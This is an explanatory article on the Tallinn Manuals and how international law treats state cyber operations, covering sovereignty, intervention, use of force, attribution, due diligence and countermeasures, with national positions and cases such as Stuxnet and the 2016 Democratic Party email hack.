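# The Tallinn Manuals on International Law and Cyber Operations

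## What are the Tallinn Manuals, and who wrote them?

The Tallinn Manuals are two books that set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations, the use of computers and networks to spy on, disrupt or damage a target. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the United States Naval War College, directed the work on both and edited them. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* came out in 2013 and covers when states may use force against each other and how wars may be fought. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* followed in 2017. It replaces the first book (which lawyers now call Tallinn Manual 1.0), keeps most of its rules with some changes, and adds the law of peacetime. Both are meant for lawyers who advise governments and armed forces.

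The manuals are named after Tallinn, the capital of Estonia and home of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), which invited the authors and hosted their meetings. The manuals are not treaties or NATO policy, and no state has signed them.

### Was cyberspace lawless?

In the spring of 2007, after Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial, floods of junk traffic knocked the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers offline. Lawyers had studied such operations before, and the Naval War College held the first major legal conference on them in 1999. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, lawyers turned their attention to terrorism for some years. The operations against Estonia revived their interest in the subject. That interest continued after cyber operations against Georgia during its 2008 war with Russia, and after the Stuxnet worm targeted Iranian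 nuclear facilities.

NATO accredited the CCDCOE in 2008, but the centre is outside NATO's command structure and gets no NATO money. When the first manual appeared, the centre's eleven sponsor countries were all NATO members, including Estonia, Germany and the United States.

At that point no treaty dealt with cyber warfare, and nobody could say with confidence that international law governed cyber operations. Schmitt describes a wide range of views. At one end was an opinion of the International Court of Justice that the law of armed conflict covers any use of force "regardless of the weapons employed", which would include a computer worm. At the other was the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, under which a state may generally do whatever international law does not forbid, and no rule forbade hacking by name. Both manuals record the experts' unanimous view that existing law applies to cyber operations.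 By 2017, Schmitt reports, most states agreed, as did NATO and two United Nations expert groups. The harder question that remained was how rules older than the internet apply to it.

### Treaties, custom and wrongful acts

International law has no legislature. States make most of it themselves, through treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. Customary international law is unwritten and binds every state, with a possible exception for a "persistent objector" that openly opposed a rule while it was forming.

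A custom requires a general practice among states and their belief that the law requires the practice. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*. Governments refrain from arresting foreign ambassadors and believe the law requires them to, so this is a custom. Rolling out red carpets for visiting presidents is not, because no one thinks the law demands it.

The same rule can exist in both treaty and custom. The United States never joined the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, which hold much of the detailed law on choosing targets in war. Where a passage of the Protocols also reflects custom, the United States must follow the custom anyway. The manuals often treat treaty wording as an accurate statement of custom. The 2013 rule on what counts as a military objective, for instance, is nearly identical to an article of the first Protocol.

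Customary international law is hard to identify in cyberspace. States classify most of their operations, so little of their practice is visible, and they seldom explain in public what they think the law requires. The Tallinn Manuals therefore rely mainly on what older, general custom implies for computers.

A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it under international law breaches an obligation it owes. If a country's military intelligence service shuts down a neighbour's power grid, attribution is easy because the service is an organ of the state, and the argument will be about which obligation the state broke. If a criminal gang does the same for ransom, entirely on its own account, its conduct is not attributable to the state and so is not an internationally wrongful act, even if the damage is identical.

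### The first manual

Private groups of lawyers have written manuals on the law of war since the Oxford Manual of 1880. More recent ones cover war at sea (1994) and air and missile warfare (2009). In September 2009 a small group met in Tallinn, decided that cyber warfare deserved a manual too, and drew up a table of contents. The CCDCOE then invited a larger group, the International Group of Experts ("the experts"), to write it.

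Each expert first researched a topic and proposed rules for it. Three teams reworked the combined draft, and the whole group argued over the results in eight three-day meetings between 2010 and 2012, sometimes sending passages back to the teams. An editorial committee then met twelve times in Tallinn or Berlin, and thirteen outside reviewers commented. In July 2012 the experts approved the final text, which has 95 rules.

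Three organisations sent observers: the International Committee of the Red Cross, because of its special role in the law of armed conflict; NATO's Allied Command Transformation, as a likely multinational user of the book; and US Cyber Command, for its operational experience. The observers took a full part in discussion and drafting, but the experts could adopt a rule without their consent.

The experts had to adopt each numbered "black-letter" rule unanimously. Each rule is a sentence or short passage that they accepted as a statement of customary law, unless the text expressly refers to a treaty. Schmitt acknowledges that some members wanted stricter or looser standards than those published, and that the group drafted broadly where there was little law to draw on. A black-letter rule can therefore be quite general, with the disagreement set out in the commentary beneath it.

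The commentary uses set phrases to indicate how many experts held a view. Jensen, a member of both groups of experts, explains them in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*. "Some of the Experts" usually means several people or a small minority, and "a few" normally means one, sometimes two. Where the text has the experts "acknowledging" a view, none of them held it, but they knew that others reasonably did. Jensen gives the example of a state's power to regulate what its citizens do online abroad. All the experts accepted that power, but a few doubted that it extended to the data those citizens create. A reader who cites the manual for a proposition about data therefore needs to know how much support it had among the experts.

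### The second manual

Most hostile cyber activity falls far below the level of war, and the 2013 book contained little about it. That year the CCDCOE started a second project to cover sovereignty, state responsibility, human rights, diplomatic law, and the law of the sea, air and space, among other subjects.

Few lawyers know all these fields, so the order of work changed. Specialists wrote first drafts, the editors revised them, and more than fifty peer reviewers criticised them. A new group of experts then went through the text in three week-long sessions in 2015 and 2016, and adopted it in 2016. The published book has 154 rules.

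States had kept their distance from the first manual. For the second, the Dutch foreign ministry invited them to comment unofficially and confidentially on the drafts at three two-day meetings in The Hague. Schmitt counts delegations from over fifty "States and international organisations", while Jensen counts over fifty states alone and says that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council attended. Some governments also sent written comments, and the experts changed the text in response to many of them. The experts still made the final decisions. At a public talk recorded in the Asser Institute's *The Tallinn Manual 2.0 and The Hague Process* (2016), Schmitt said that they would print as rules only what they themselves believed to be customary law.

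Accounts of the second manual differ on how many experts wrote it. The CCDCOE gives nineteen international law experts, while the publisher's description of Schmitt (2017) gives twenty. The University of Amsterdam's catalogue entry for the book, under Schmitt, Vihul and colleagues (2017), has twenty names. One of them, Bernhards Blumbergs, was a technical expert, so the likely explanation is nineteen lawyers and twenty people. (The 2013 book has a similar wobble: its description promises twenty scholars and practitioners, and the list inside has nineteen names, Schmitt's included.)

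Five members of the second group had also been in the first: Schmitt, Jensen, Terry Gill, Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg and Sean Watts. Gary Brown, the US Cyber Command observer in the first round, became an author in the second.

### What authority do they have?

Schmitt presents Tallinn Manual 2.0 as "an objective restatement of the *lex lata*", the law as it stands, as opposed to *lex ferenda*, the law as somebody would like it to be. He also calls it only an expression of the experts' opinions. The two descriptions are compatible because a rule in the manual binds states only if it correctly describes custom, and it would then bind them even if the manual had never been written. The Statute of the International Court of Justice lets judges consult the writings of leading scholars as an aid to finding the law, which is about as much formal standing as a manual can have.

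Schmitt was more guarded in 2013, when he wrote that it would be an exaggeration to call every assertion in the manual an incontrovertible restatement of international law, because practice and *opinio juris* were so scarce. The 2017 introduction has no such sentence, although it reports the same scarcity.

Where evidence was lacking, the first group relied on its own judgment. Schmitt says its conclusions about custom ultimately rest on the experts' professional knowledge and experience, so their backgrounds matter. The participants' list in Schmitt (2013) includes no institution outside North America, Europe and Australia, and eleven of the nineteen experts had a current or former post at a military or defence institution. (Jensen writes that the group came primarily from the "Western Hemisphere"; "the West" would be more accurate.) The reference material had a similar slant. For guidance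 on the law of war, the group regularly used the American, British, Canadian and German military manuals, which represent four allied governments rather than states worldwide. Schmitt gives fair reasons for using them. Lawyers generally find these four especially useful, they are public, and some of the experts had helped to write them.

The CCDCOE answered this criticism by including members from Belarus, China, Japan and Thailand in the second group, as well as specialists in human rights, space and telecommunications law. In a launch statement carried by Defense Daily, Schmitt called the group "diverse, experienced and global". Together with the meetings in The Hague, the wider membership is a real improvement for the peacetime chapters. It does much less for the rest of the book, because the rules on war and the use of force still represent the views of the first group alone, which also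 approved the changes to them. Of the 2013 rules, the second group replaced only the first nine, which covered matters such as sovereignty and state responsibility.

Broader membership does not answer the other objection, that no one can restate law without shaping it. Boer (2019), in *Lex Lata comes with a Date*, argues that a manual has to present its contents as existing law to be useful to readers such as a legal adviser writing a memorandum for a minister. She leaves aside whether the experts got the law right and argues that later state practice cannot easily disprove their claim. The experts stated the law as of June 2012 in the first book and June 2016 in the second. If states later act differently, the experts can reply that the law has changed since, or point to the leeway in the commentary. Boer quotes Schmitt telling an audience in 2013 that some of the rules would not last because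 states would be unwilling to accept them. He was "absolutely convinced", for example, that the United States would treat a massively disruptive cyberattack as an armed attack even if it caused no damage or injury.

*Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the drafters plainly want to push states into developing the law, though they disclaim any wish to drive it themselves. It says a government that stays silent risks letting private projects nudge the law in a direction it does not want, and gives this as the reason the Dutch sponsored the Hague meetings. The ministry's legal adviser, Marten Zwanenburg, gave a milder explanation to an audience at the Asser Institute, saying that too few states were taking part in the debate and that clear rules would make conduct more predictable.

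The word "restatement" seems fair for many of the black-letter rules, which are often little more than statements that an old principle also applies online. It fits the commentary less well, because the experts had to make choices on questions they could not settle from sources that predate computers, such as whether a computer that stops working has suffered "damage". They usually acknowledged making these choices.

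### The third edition

The CCDCOE launched Tallinn Manual 3.0 in 2021 as a five-year project to revise the existing text to reflect what states had since done and said. It opened an online tool through which experts anywhere could propose changes to the rules and commentary. The new edition will be non-binding, like the others. Schmitt is again the director, and the general editors are Schmitt, Liis Vihul, who managed the first two projects, and Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at the University of Reading.

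Some of the new edition has clearly been drafted. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) reports that Webb and Moynihan had written on the peaceful settlement of disputes, presumably for that edition. But in August 2026 Just Security's author page for Marko Milanovic still described the project as "ongoing", and no third edition had appeared by early December, at the end of the planned five years.

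The editors have far more to work with than their predecessors had. Schmitt's main argument for a revision was that governments had begun to publish increasingly detailed national positions, which are formal statements of how they think international law applies in cyberspace. But in October 2026 Khotcholava (2026) counted only 37 of the UN's 193 member states that had published one, in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, a commentary for the UN's disarmament research institute.

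## Which cyber operations do the manuals forbid, and do states agree?

Under Tallinn Manual 2.0, cyber operations are subject to the existing limits on how states may treat each other. In rising order of seriousness, the manual forbids operations that violate another state's sovereignty, intervene in its affairs, or amount to a use of force. The gravest uses of force are armed attacks, which entitle the victim to fight back. These rules cover only operations legally attributable to a state. The manual contains no general ban on hacking. Spying on another government's computers, for example, is not unlawful in itself, although the way a state does it may be.

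In *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, Schmitt and Vihul (2017) call the sovereignty rule the most significant red line, because hostile operations seldom reach the higher thresholds. Governments also disagree about this rule more than any other.

### Sovereignty

Rule 4 bars a state from cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. According to the experts, an operation can do this by harming the target state's territorial integrity, which depends on what the operation does in that state's territory. It can also violate sovereignty by interfering with or usurping "inherently governmental functions", which belong to the state alone, such as holding elections or collecting taxes.

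The territorial test is easiest to apply when the hacker is physically inside the target state. Jensen gives the experts' example of a state's agent who uses a USB stick to plant malware in another country, which they regarded as a violation. A majority also regarded cyber espionage as a violation when the person carrying it out is inside the target state.

But most operations are remote, and no agent crosses a border. The experts reasoned by analogy with bombs and trespassing soldiers, and agreed that a remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage. They agreed that it also does so if it stops a computer from working and the computer needs new hardware, such as a hard drive. Schmitt and Vihul argue that a server park with permanently disabled systems is as useless to its owner as one in ruins.

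Beyond that, the experts disagreed about whether to count operations that force the owner to reinstall an operating system, delete data without stopping the machine, install a back door, or overwhelm a website for a few days. The junk traffic that hit Estonia in 2007 and led to the project is therefore among the cases they could not settle on territorial grounds.

Under the governmental-functions test, an operation can violate sovereignty without causing damage. A state that disrupts another's benefit payments interferes with a governmental function, and police who search a foreign server without permission may usurp one. The experts agreed unanimously on the principle but did not list all the functions it covers. Schmitt and Vihul point out that this kind of violation can be more dangerous than a territorial one. They think the destructive hack of Sony Pictures in 2014 violated American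 sovereignty on territorial grounds, if a state was responsible, but they consider it a lesser threat to national security than interference with an election.

Governments that accept the rule have started to say which intermediate effects violate it. Canada says that loss of functionality may violate sovereignty but that "negligible or de minimis effects" do not, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit, a public database of such statements. Germany says that an operation can violate sovereignty even if the victim is not critical infrastructure.

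### Is sovereignty a rule at all?

In 2017 Gary Corn, the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, and Robert Taylor, a former Pentagon lawyer, argued that the experts had the law wrong. They considered sovereignty a principle underlying binding rules, such as the bans on intervention and force, but not itself a rule that states can break. They saw specific prohibitions on intrusions by air, sea and land, but none on cyber operations. They also worried that a sovereignty rule would stop states from spying and from disrupting terrorists' servers in third countries.

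Schmitt and Vihul cited judgments of the International Court of Justice in reply. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the court held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in its waters. It ruled similarly against Nicaragua for digging channels and stationing troops on Costa Rican territory. The court did not find unlawful force or intervention in either case, so they argued that the rule each state broke must have been sovereignty. On terrorism, they noted that an operation causing neither damage nor loss of functionality may well be lawful under Rule 4. They also warned that other governments, including China, which defines terrorism very broadly, could use any exception for counterterrorism.

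The judgments are good evidence that a state can violate sovereignty as such, but weaker evidence about remote operations, because both cases involved people and equipment on another state's territory. The experts' extension to remote effects is sensible, but it remains an analogy until states accept it. Even Jensen, one of the experts who joined the consensus on Rule 4, proposed a third view in his own article, that what sovereignty requires varies between domains and with states' practical needs.

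Britain rejected the rule outright. In a May 2018 speech quoted on the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Sovereignty* page, its Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said there was "no such rule as a matter of current international law". On this view, an operation that falls short of prohibited intervention may be unfriendly but is lawful. The United States has been less definite. A State Department lawyer said in 2016 that an operation below the level of force could violate international law in some circumstances. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel found too little state practice to conclude that customary international law generally prohibits such operations.

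France took the opposite view in 2019, claiming that any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems, or any effect that a state produces on French territory by digital means, breaches its sovereignty. In a letter to parliament the same year, the Dutch government called respect for sovereignty an obligation in its own right and broadly endorsed Rule 4. *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, also counts NATO's 2020 doctrine for cyberspace operations among the allies' statements of their legal views. Under the doctrine, a cyber operation can violate sovereignty, but Britain attached a reservation repeating its own position.

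The African Union's common position of January 2024 is the strictest. It treats any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another's territory as unlawful, whether or not it causes harm. Nearly all remote espionage requires such access, so the position would outlaw a practice that the experts thought lawful in itself. The experts' rule is therefore stricter than the British position but less strict than the African and French ones.

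The dispute matters less for severe operations. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a 2026 survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, published by the CCDCOE. They found that most NATO allies would probably treat an operation that causes physical damage, injury or death as a breach of sovereignty, and would not treat one with trivial effects as a breach. For operations between these extremes, the answer depends on the facts.

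### Intervention

Rule 66 forbids a state to intervene in another's internal or external affairs by cyber means. To break the rule, an operation must be coercive and must concern a matter that international law leaves the target state free to decide, such as its political system or foreign policy. The experts took these two elements from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, a case about American support for rebels.

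A state coerces another if it breaks into its vote-counting system and changes the totals, because this takes the choice of government away from the voters. Flooding social media with false stories about a candidate may badly mislead voters, but it leaves the choice to them. The experts regarded propaganda and criticism as attempts to persuade, which are not coercive. Other cases are harder to classify. Germany's 2021 position is that disinformation could count as coercion if it deliberately incites riots serious enough to obstruct an election. Lawyers still disagree about whether Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails in 2016, which altered no votes, was coercive.

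The experts also disagreed about what coercion means. Most required an effort to influence what the target state decides or does. A few thought it enough to deprive the state of control over the matter. If a government disabled a rival's hospital computers out of spite and demanded nothing, it would probably not meet the majority's test, because it wanted no change of policy. The rival's loss of control over public health care could be enough for the minority.

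Several governments have since moved towards the minority. Australia describes coercive means as those that deprive a state of the ability to control or govern such matters. In 2022 Suella Braverman, then Britain's Attorney General, gave disrupting essential medical care and energy supplies as examples of possible intervention. Britain can therefore condemn as intervention much of the conduct that the sovereignty rule would forbid, even though it denies that rule.

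### Force and armed attack

Rule 68 applies the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force to cyber operations. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Israel's national position gives the example of hacking a railway's controls in a way expected to make trains collide.

Economic and political pressure has traditionally been outside the ban. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force* page records that the Charter's drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force. For operations that do serious harm without physical damage, the experts offered eight factors based on criteria from Schmitt's earlier academic work. They presented these factors as a guide to how governments would probably react, not as legal requirements.

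The table applies them to Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant.

| Factor | What to consider | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Harm to people, property and important national interests | Wrecked an estimated 1,000 centrifuges and injured nobody |
| Immediacy | How soon the harm appears | Damage built up over months |
| Directness | How closely the operation is connected to the harm | The code itself changed the centrifuges' speed |
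| Invasiveness | How far the operation penetrates protected systems | Reached a guarded plant cut off from the internet |
| Measurability | Whether observers can quantify the harm | Inspectors could see that Iran was removing centrifuges |
| Military character | Links with armed forces or military operations | Unclear; the target was a nuclear programme with a suspected military purpose |
| State involvement | How closely a state is connected to the operation | Press reports named the United States and Israel, and neither admitted it |
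| Presumptive legality | Whether the law generally permits this kind of act, as with propaganda | No general permission for sabotage |

The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* explains that, under Schmitt's approach, physical harm to people or property is severe enough by itself to make a cyber operation a use of force. Stuxnet caused such harm, so it was a use of force whatever the other seven factors suggest, and it would be unlawful unless the attackers could justify it, for instance as self-defence. It is also a poor test of the factors, which are meant for cases without physical damage.

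Governments have been slower than the experts to call a cyber operation a use of force. Brazil observed in 2021 that no state was understood to have ever claimed that a cyberattack broke the ban on force. That includes Iran, the target of Stuxnet, so the easiest case in the manuals has no clear support from the state that was attacked.

The 2013 experts disagreed about whether the damage at Natanz was enough to make Stuxnet an armed attack as well. Under Rule 71, a state may use force in self-defence against a cyber operation that amounts to an armed attack, which again depends on its scale and effects. The court in *Nicaragua* reserved the term for the "most grave" uses of force. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger self-defence, a position the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Self-defence* page calls an outlier. On the American view, Iran would have had a right to defend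 itself if Stuxnet was an unlawful use of force, but any forcible response had to be necessary and proportionate.

The experts also disagreed about purely economic harm. They considered an operation that crashes a major stock exchange. Some would not call this an armed attack because it causes no physical damage or injury, while others thought sufficiently catastrophic consequences should count.

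France openly sides with the second group. It said in a 2019 paper that substantial loss of life or considerable "physical or economic damage" could make a cyberattack an armed attack. It also listed financing or training people to carry out cyberattacks against France as a possible use of force, whereas the experts, following *Nicaragua*, held that funding alone is not enough. The Dutch government is more cautious, saying in 2019 that it could not rule out that an operation with a very serious financial or economic impact might be a use of force.

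Other states are undecided. Finland says that the collapse of a country's financial system "merits further consideration", and Italy calls including mere loss of functionality controversial but possibly justified. Ireland would include serious impairment of critical infrastructure even without physical damage. Ireland and Finland both appeal to the Charter's object and purpose, Ireland to bring the ban up to date and Finland to caution against escalation. Finland's concern seems more serious for armed attacks, because if a market crash can be one, a government may lawfully respond to it with military force.

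### Attacks in wartime

In an armed conflict, many of the rules that protect civilians apply only to an "attack", which Rule 92 defines as a cyber operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the experts counted a computer as damaged if it needed new parts to work again. Most also thought that data is not an "object", because it is intangible, so wiping a civilian archive without affecting the machines would not be an attack. A minority disagreed, at least for some civilian data. The question matters in Ukraine, where the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024) counts more than 15 types of Russian data-wiping malware. It also matters when physical weapons hit data centres, as in March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The buildings and servers are plainly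 objects. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, they were lawful targets only if enemy forces were using them for military purposes or were going to, and no public information showed that they were. Even when a data centre is a lawful target, an attacker must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and whether lost civilian data counts as harm depends on whether data is an object. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also raises the question of whether military data can itself be a lawful target. Milanovic and Schmitt's *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (2026) examines the justifications for Russian and Ukrainian attacks on data centres.

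### How many states have spoken?

The 37 national positions that Khotcholava counted come mostly from the global north. But the figure leaves out many governments that have spoken only through a regional body, such as the African Union, which has 55 members. On 18 November 2024, the European Union's 27 members adopted a joint declaration on international law in cyberspace, which affirms that states must respect each other's sovereignty there.

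Kasper and Veersalu found that 17 of NATO's 32 members had published national positions by early 2026, and that ten more were covered only by the EU declaration. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published nothing. No ally wanted a new treaty. Kasper and Veersalu warn that the statements differ in detail and that a government's silence on a point does not mean it agrees.

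Russia wants a treaty and denies that existing rules are sufficient. Both Russia and China accept that the UN Charter applies to cyberspace. But *Taming the Lawless Void* (Schmitt 2020) recounts that in 2017 they and Cuba were among the states that blocked a UN report over its references to self-defence and the law of war, although they had earlier signalled that they accepted both. China has argued that applying the law of war would encourage the militarisation of cyberspace. It is much keener on sovereignty, which it takes to include control over its domestic internet. Schmitt and Vihul note that when Western governments raise human rights online, their opponents invoke sovereignty in response. China may therefore support the principle without accepting the experts' version of it in Rule 4.

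A national position does not bind other states. It can be evidence of how a government interprets a treaty such as the UN Charter, or of the *opinio juris* needed for customary law, but neither use lets a minority of governments settle the law for the rest. Schmitt thought in 2020 that new customary rules were unlikely to form soon, partly because states rarely condemn each other's operations as illegal. He expected most change to come from interpretation of existing rules, and the national positions consist mainly of such interpretation.

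The exact legal weight of these national positions remains uncertain. Kubo Mačák, a law professor at Exeter who leads the Cyber Law Toolkit team, recommends that governments state what legal significance they intend. Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* reports that he also sees a possible role for the International Court of Justice, which could give an advisory opinion, and for the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. In the meantime, a position may matter most to the government that issued it. France has claimed that any state's cyberattack on French systems breaches French sovereignty, so it would struggle to defend a similar operation of its own abroad.

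## When is a state responsible, and do governments use these rules?

A victim invoking the rules on sovereignty, intervention or force must first show that the operation is legally attributable to a state. *Beyond State-Centrism* (Schmitt and Watts, 2016) points out that without that link there is no violation, "no matter how destructive or injurious" the operation is.

### Technical and legal attribution

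Technical attribution means finding out who carried out a cyber operation. Investigators trace the operation to a machine, then to the person using it, and then, if they can, to whoever gave the orders. Hackers make this difficult by working through other people's computers. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, quotes an example from John Carlin, a former US assistant attorney general, in which someone in Eastern Europe attacks an American target from hijacked computers in the Middle East, so that the attack seems to come from the Middle East. A state can also spoof, or imitate, another state's internet addresses.

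Even if investigators know a hacker's name, address and employer, lawyers must still decide whether international law attributes the hacker's actions to a state.

Under Rule 15, a state is responsible for the cyber operations of its organs, such as its armed forces and intelligence agencies, and of private bodies that its law empowers to do government work. *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law* (Schmitt, 2017) gives the example of a security company hired to gather evidence for criminal prosecutions. The state remains responsible even if the agency or company exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

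Rule 17 covers non-state actors. A private group's operation is attributable to a state if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state "acknowledges and adopts" the operation as its own. Adoption is rare because the state must both endorse the operation and help to keep it going. The leading case is the 1979 seizure of American diplomats in Tehran. The International Court of Justice held Iran responsible because its government endorsed the hostage-taking and enabled it to continue.

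A state gives instructions when, for example, it recruits hackers as auxiliaries and tells them which targets to hit. The state is generally not responsible for what they do beyond those instructions. If a government tells a group to plant malware in a rival's official networks and the group uses it against a third country instead, the attack on the third country is not attributable to the government. It would be attributable if the government's soldiers had carried out the attack.

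For direction or control, the experts adopted the "effective control" test from the court's *Nicaragua* judgment. The state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and the conduct must have been an integral part of it. Paying the hackers, training them and supplying their malware do not meet the test. Such help can itself be unlawful, as a prohibited intervention or even a use of force, but the state is then responsible only for the help.

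### The Democratic Party emails

On 22 July 2016 the website WikiLeaks published more than 18,000 emails stolen from the Democratic National Committee, the US Democratic Party's governing body. The committee's security firm, CrowdStrike, had needed only a day to conclude that the hackers were in Russia. But "there is a big difference between saying that Russians hacked and Russia hacked", as the *Texas Law Review* essay puts it. The US government did not formally blame the Russian government until 7 October. In January 2017 American intelligence agencies published their conclusion that President Vladimir Putin had ordered the campaign, and that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had passed stolen material to WikiLeaks.

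If the agencies were right, legal attribution is simple, because the GRU is a state organ and Rule 15 applies without proof that Moscow controlled the hackers. The case would have been much harder if the hackers had been private. In early December 2016 American officials still had no specific intelligence that the Russian government had directed the hackers to give the emails to WikiLeaks. If private hackers had stolen the emails at Moscow's direction but handed them over on their own initiative, Russia would not have been responsible for the handover under the effective control test. The publication of the emails hurt the Democrats most, so a government that uses private hackers and leaves the last step to them can avoid responsibility for the most damaging part of an operation.

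A legal case against Russia would have required the United States to show a breach of international law as well as attribution, and the dispute over coercion left the breach in doubt.

### How much proof?

The experts found no fixed standard of proof, but concluded that a state must act as a reasonable state would in the same or similar circumstances. What is reasonable depends on the amount of evidence and how reliable, direct and specific it is. A well-placed human source can make up for weak technical data. The experts expected a government to be more confident when making a graver accusation. They also accepted that a state under devastating attack may have to act on less evidence than one suffering a nuisance, which can wait. In the worst cases these two considerations conflict, and the manual does not rank them.

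A state need not publish its evidence, either. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts wrote that accusations "should be substantiated", but did not say how. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that a state "acts as its own judge of the facts". The *Texas Law Review* essay concludes that international law sets a very low bar for attribution. This is truer of accusations than of countermeasures, because most of the experts thought that a state which retaliates against the wrong country has itself broken the law, even if its mistake was reasonable.

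### Due diligence

A victim that cannot prove a state was behind a hack may still have a claim against the state where the hackers operate. The International Court of Justice held in *Corfu Channel* that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Rule 6 applies this duty to cyber operations. Rule 7 requires a state to take all feasible measures to end operations that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences for it.

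Austria's national position gives the example of a criminal gang in one country that encrypts the files of another country's foreign ministry and demands a ransom. The victim state traces the gang but cannot show that any government is behind it, so it notifies the country where the gang operates, which refuses to investigate. Austria regards the refusal as a breach of due diligence.

The duty depends on what a state knows, and some governments, including Austria, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, also count what it should have known. Norway adds that it is easier to show a state should have known if the hackers used well-known malware that is simple to detect. New Zealand would require actual knowledge, if the duty is binding at all.

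There is no agreed threshold for how serious the harm must be. Denmark excludes inconvenience and minor disruption. The Netherlands and the Czech Republic do not require physical damage, and the Czech Republic mentions serious consequences for hospitals.

According to Schmitt, the experts limited the duty to ending ongoing operations that the state knows about. They rejected a general duty to prevent harmful operations and a duty to monitor networks for them. The duty is to try, so a state that tries and fails to stop the hackers does not breach it, and neither does a state that lacks the technical means to try.

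Some governments now expect more than this. Ireland would require a state to take reasonable preventive steps once it knows of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction are planning a harmful operation. Austria expects every state to have the minimum equipment and staff for the task, and Costa Rica lists cybercrime laws and an emergency response team as examples of diligent behaviour. None of the three accepts a general duty to monitor. According to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), the UN expert group's 2021 report did not impose one either.

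Enenu Okwori (2026) disagrees, arguing in *The Obligation Within the Obligation* that a duty to monitor networks and infrastructure is the most important step towards preventing cyber harm. Okwori starts from the growing number of harmful attacks by non-state groups, which increasingly use computers to carry them out. The knowledge requirement does leave a gap, because a government that does not monitor its networks is unlikely to learn anything that would oblige it to act. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rethinking the Territorial Tort Exception in the Age of Proxy States* makes the related point that when attackers route an operation through another country, a victim who sues can seldom prove that the country knew.

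Okwori acknowledges that a duty to monitor would affect privacy and would be hard for states with little capacity, but leaves both issues aside. They are the main reasons governments are reluctant to accept such a duty. Austria says that due diligence is no excuse for infringing human rights, and the African Union stresses the limited resources of developing countries. ORF's *The Responsibility to Inspect* adds that a state that monitors more will know more and so be liable more often, which discourages monitoring. A general duty to monitor would partly solve that problem, because ignorance would no longer be a defence, but it would also give every government a legal reason to watch its citizens' traffic. Ireland's approach seems better because it covers known risks without requiring general surveillance.

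### Is the duty binding?

The experts agreed unanimously that due diligence is a legal obligation. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page of the Cyber Law Toolkit, lists twelve states that endorse this view, including Australia, France, Germany and Japan. The African Union, Austria and Ireland also call it an obligation.

Israel, New Zealand, Britain and the United States are not persuaded that due diligence is a customary rule in cyberspace. Israel argues that due diligence developed in environmental law, where a government can usually oversee the polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. Britain points out that states listed due diligence among the UN's voluntary norms, and infers that there is too little state practice to establish a customary rule. Canada says only that it is still studying the matter, although Okwori counts it among the sceptics.

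The American position is unclear. The United States says it has not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* that would make due diligence a general obligation, but it adds in the next sentence of its statement that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps" against it. In practice, this may differ little from what Rule 7 requires after a warning.

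The International Law Commission may help settle the question. It took up due diligence as a topic in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings to lead the work. In her first report, in April 2026, she acknowledged that the legal character of due diligence is unclear. UNIDIR expects the project to clarify how due diligence applies to cyberspace.

### What may the victim do?

If an operation is not an armed attack, a state cannot respond with force in self-defence. It has three other options.

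| Response | When a state may use it | Against whom | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as expelling diplomats | At any time | Any state | The act must be lawful in itself |
| Countermeasures (Rules 20 to 25) | After another state breaches an obligation owed to it | Only the responsible state | Must aim to end or repair the breach, be proportionate, and follow notice where feasible |
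| Plea of necessity (Rule 26) | When an essential interest faces grave and imminent peril, whoever the cause | Even a state that has done nothing wrong | Must be the only way to protect the interest, and must not put another state in comparable peril |

Countermeasures need not be cyber operations or target the agency responsible. Schmitt suggests that a state hacked by another's security service could close its territorial sea to that state's ships, or hack private companies in that state, if the response is proportionate to the injury. A state may not use countermeasures to punish. It must normally announce its plans and give the other state a chance to stop, but the experts required notice only where feasible, because a warning may allow the target to block a cyber countermeasure.

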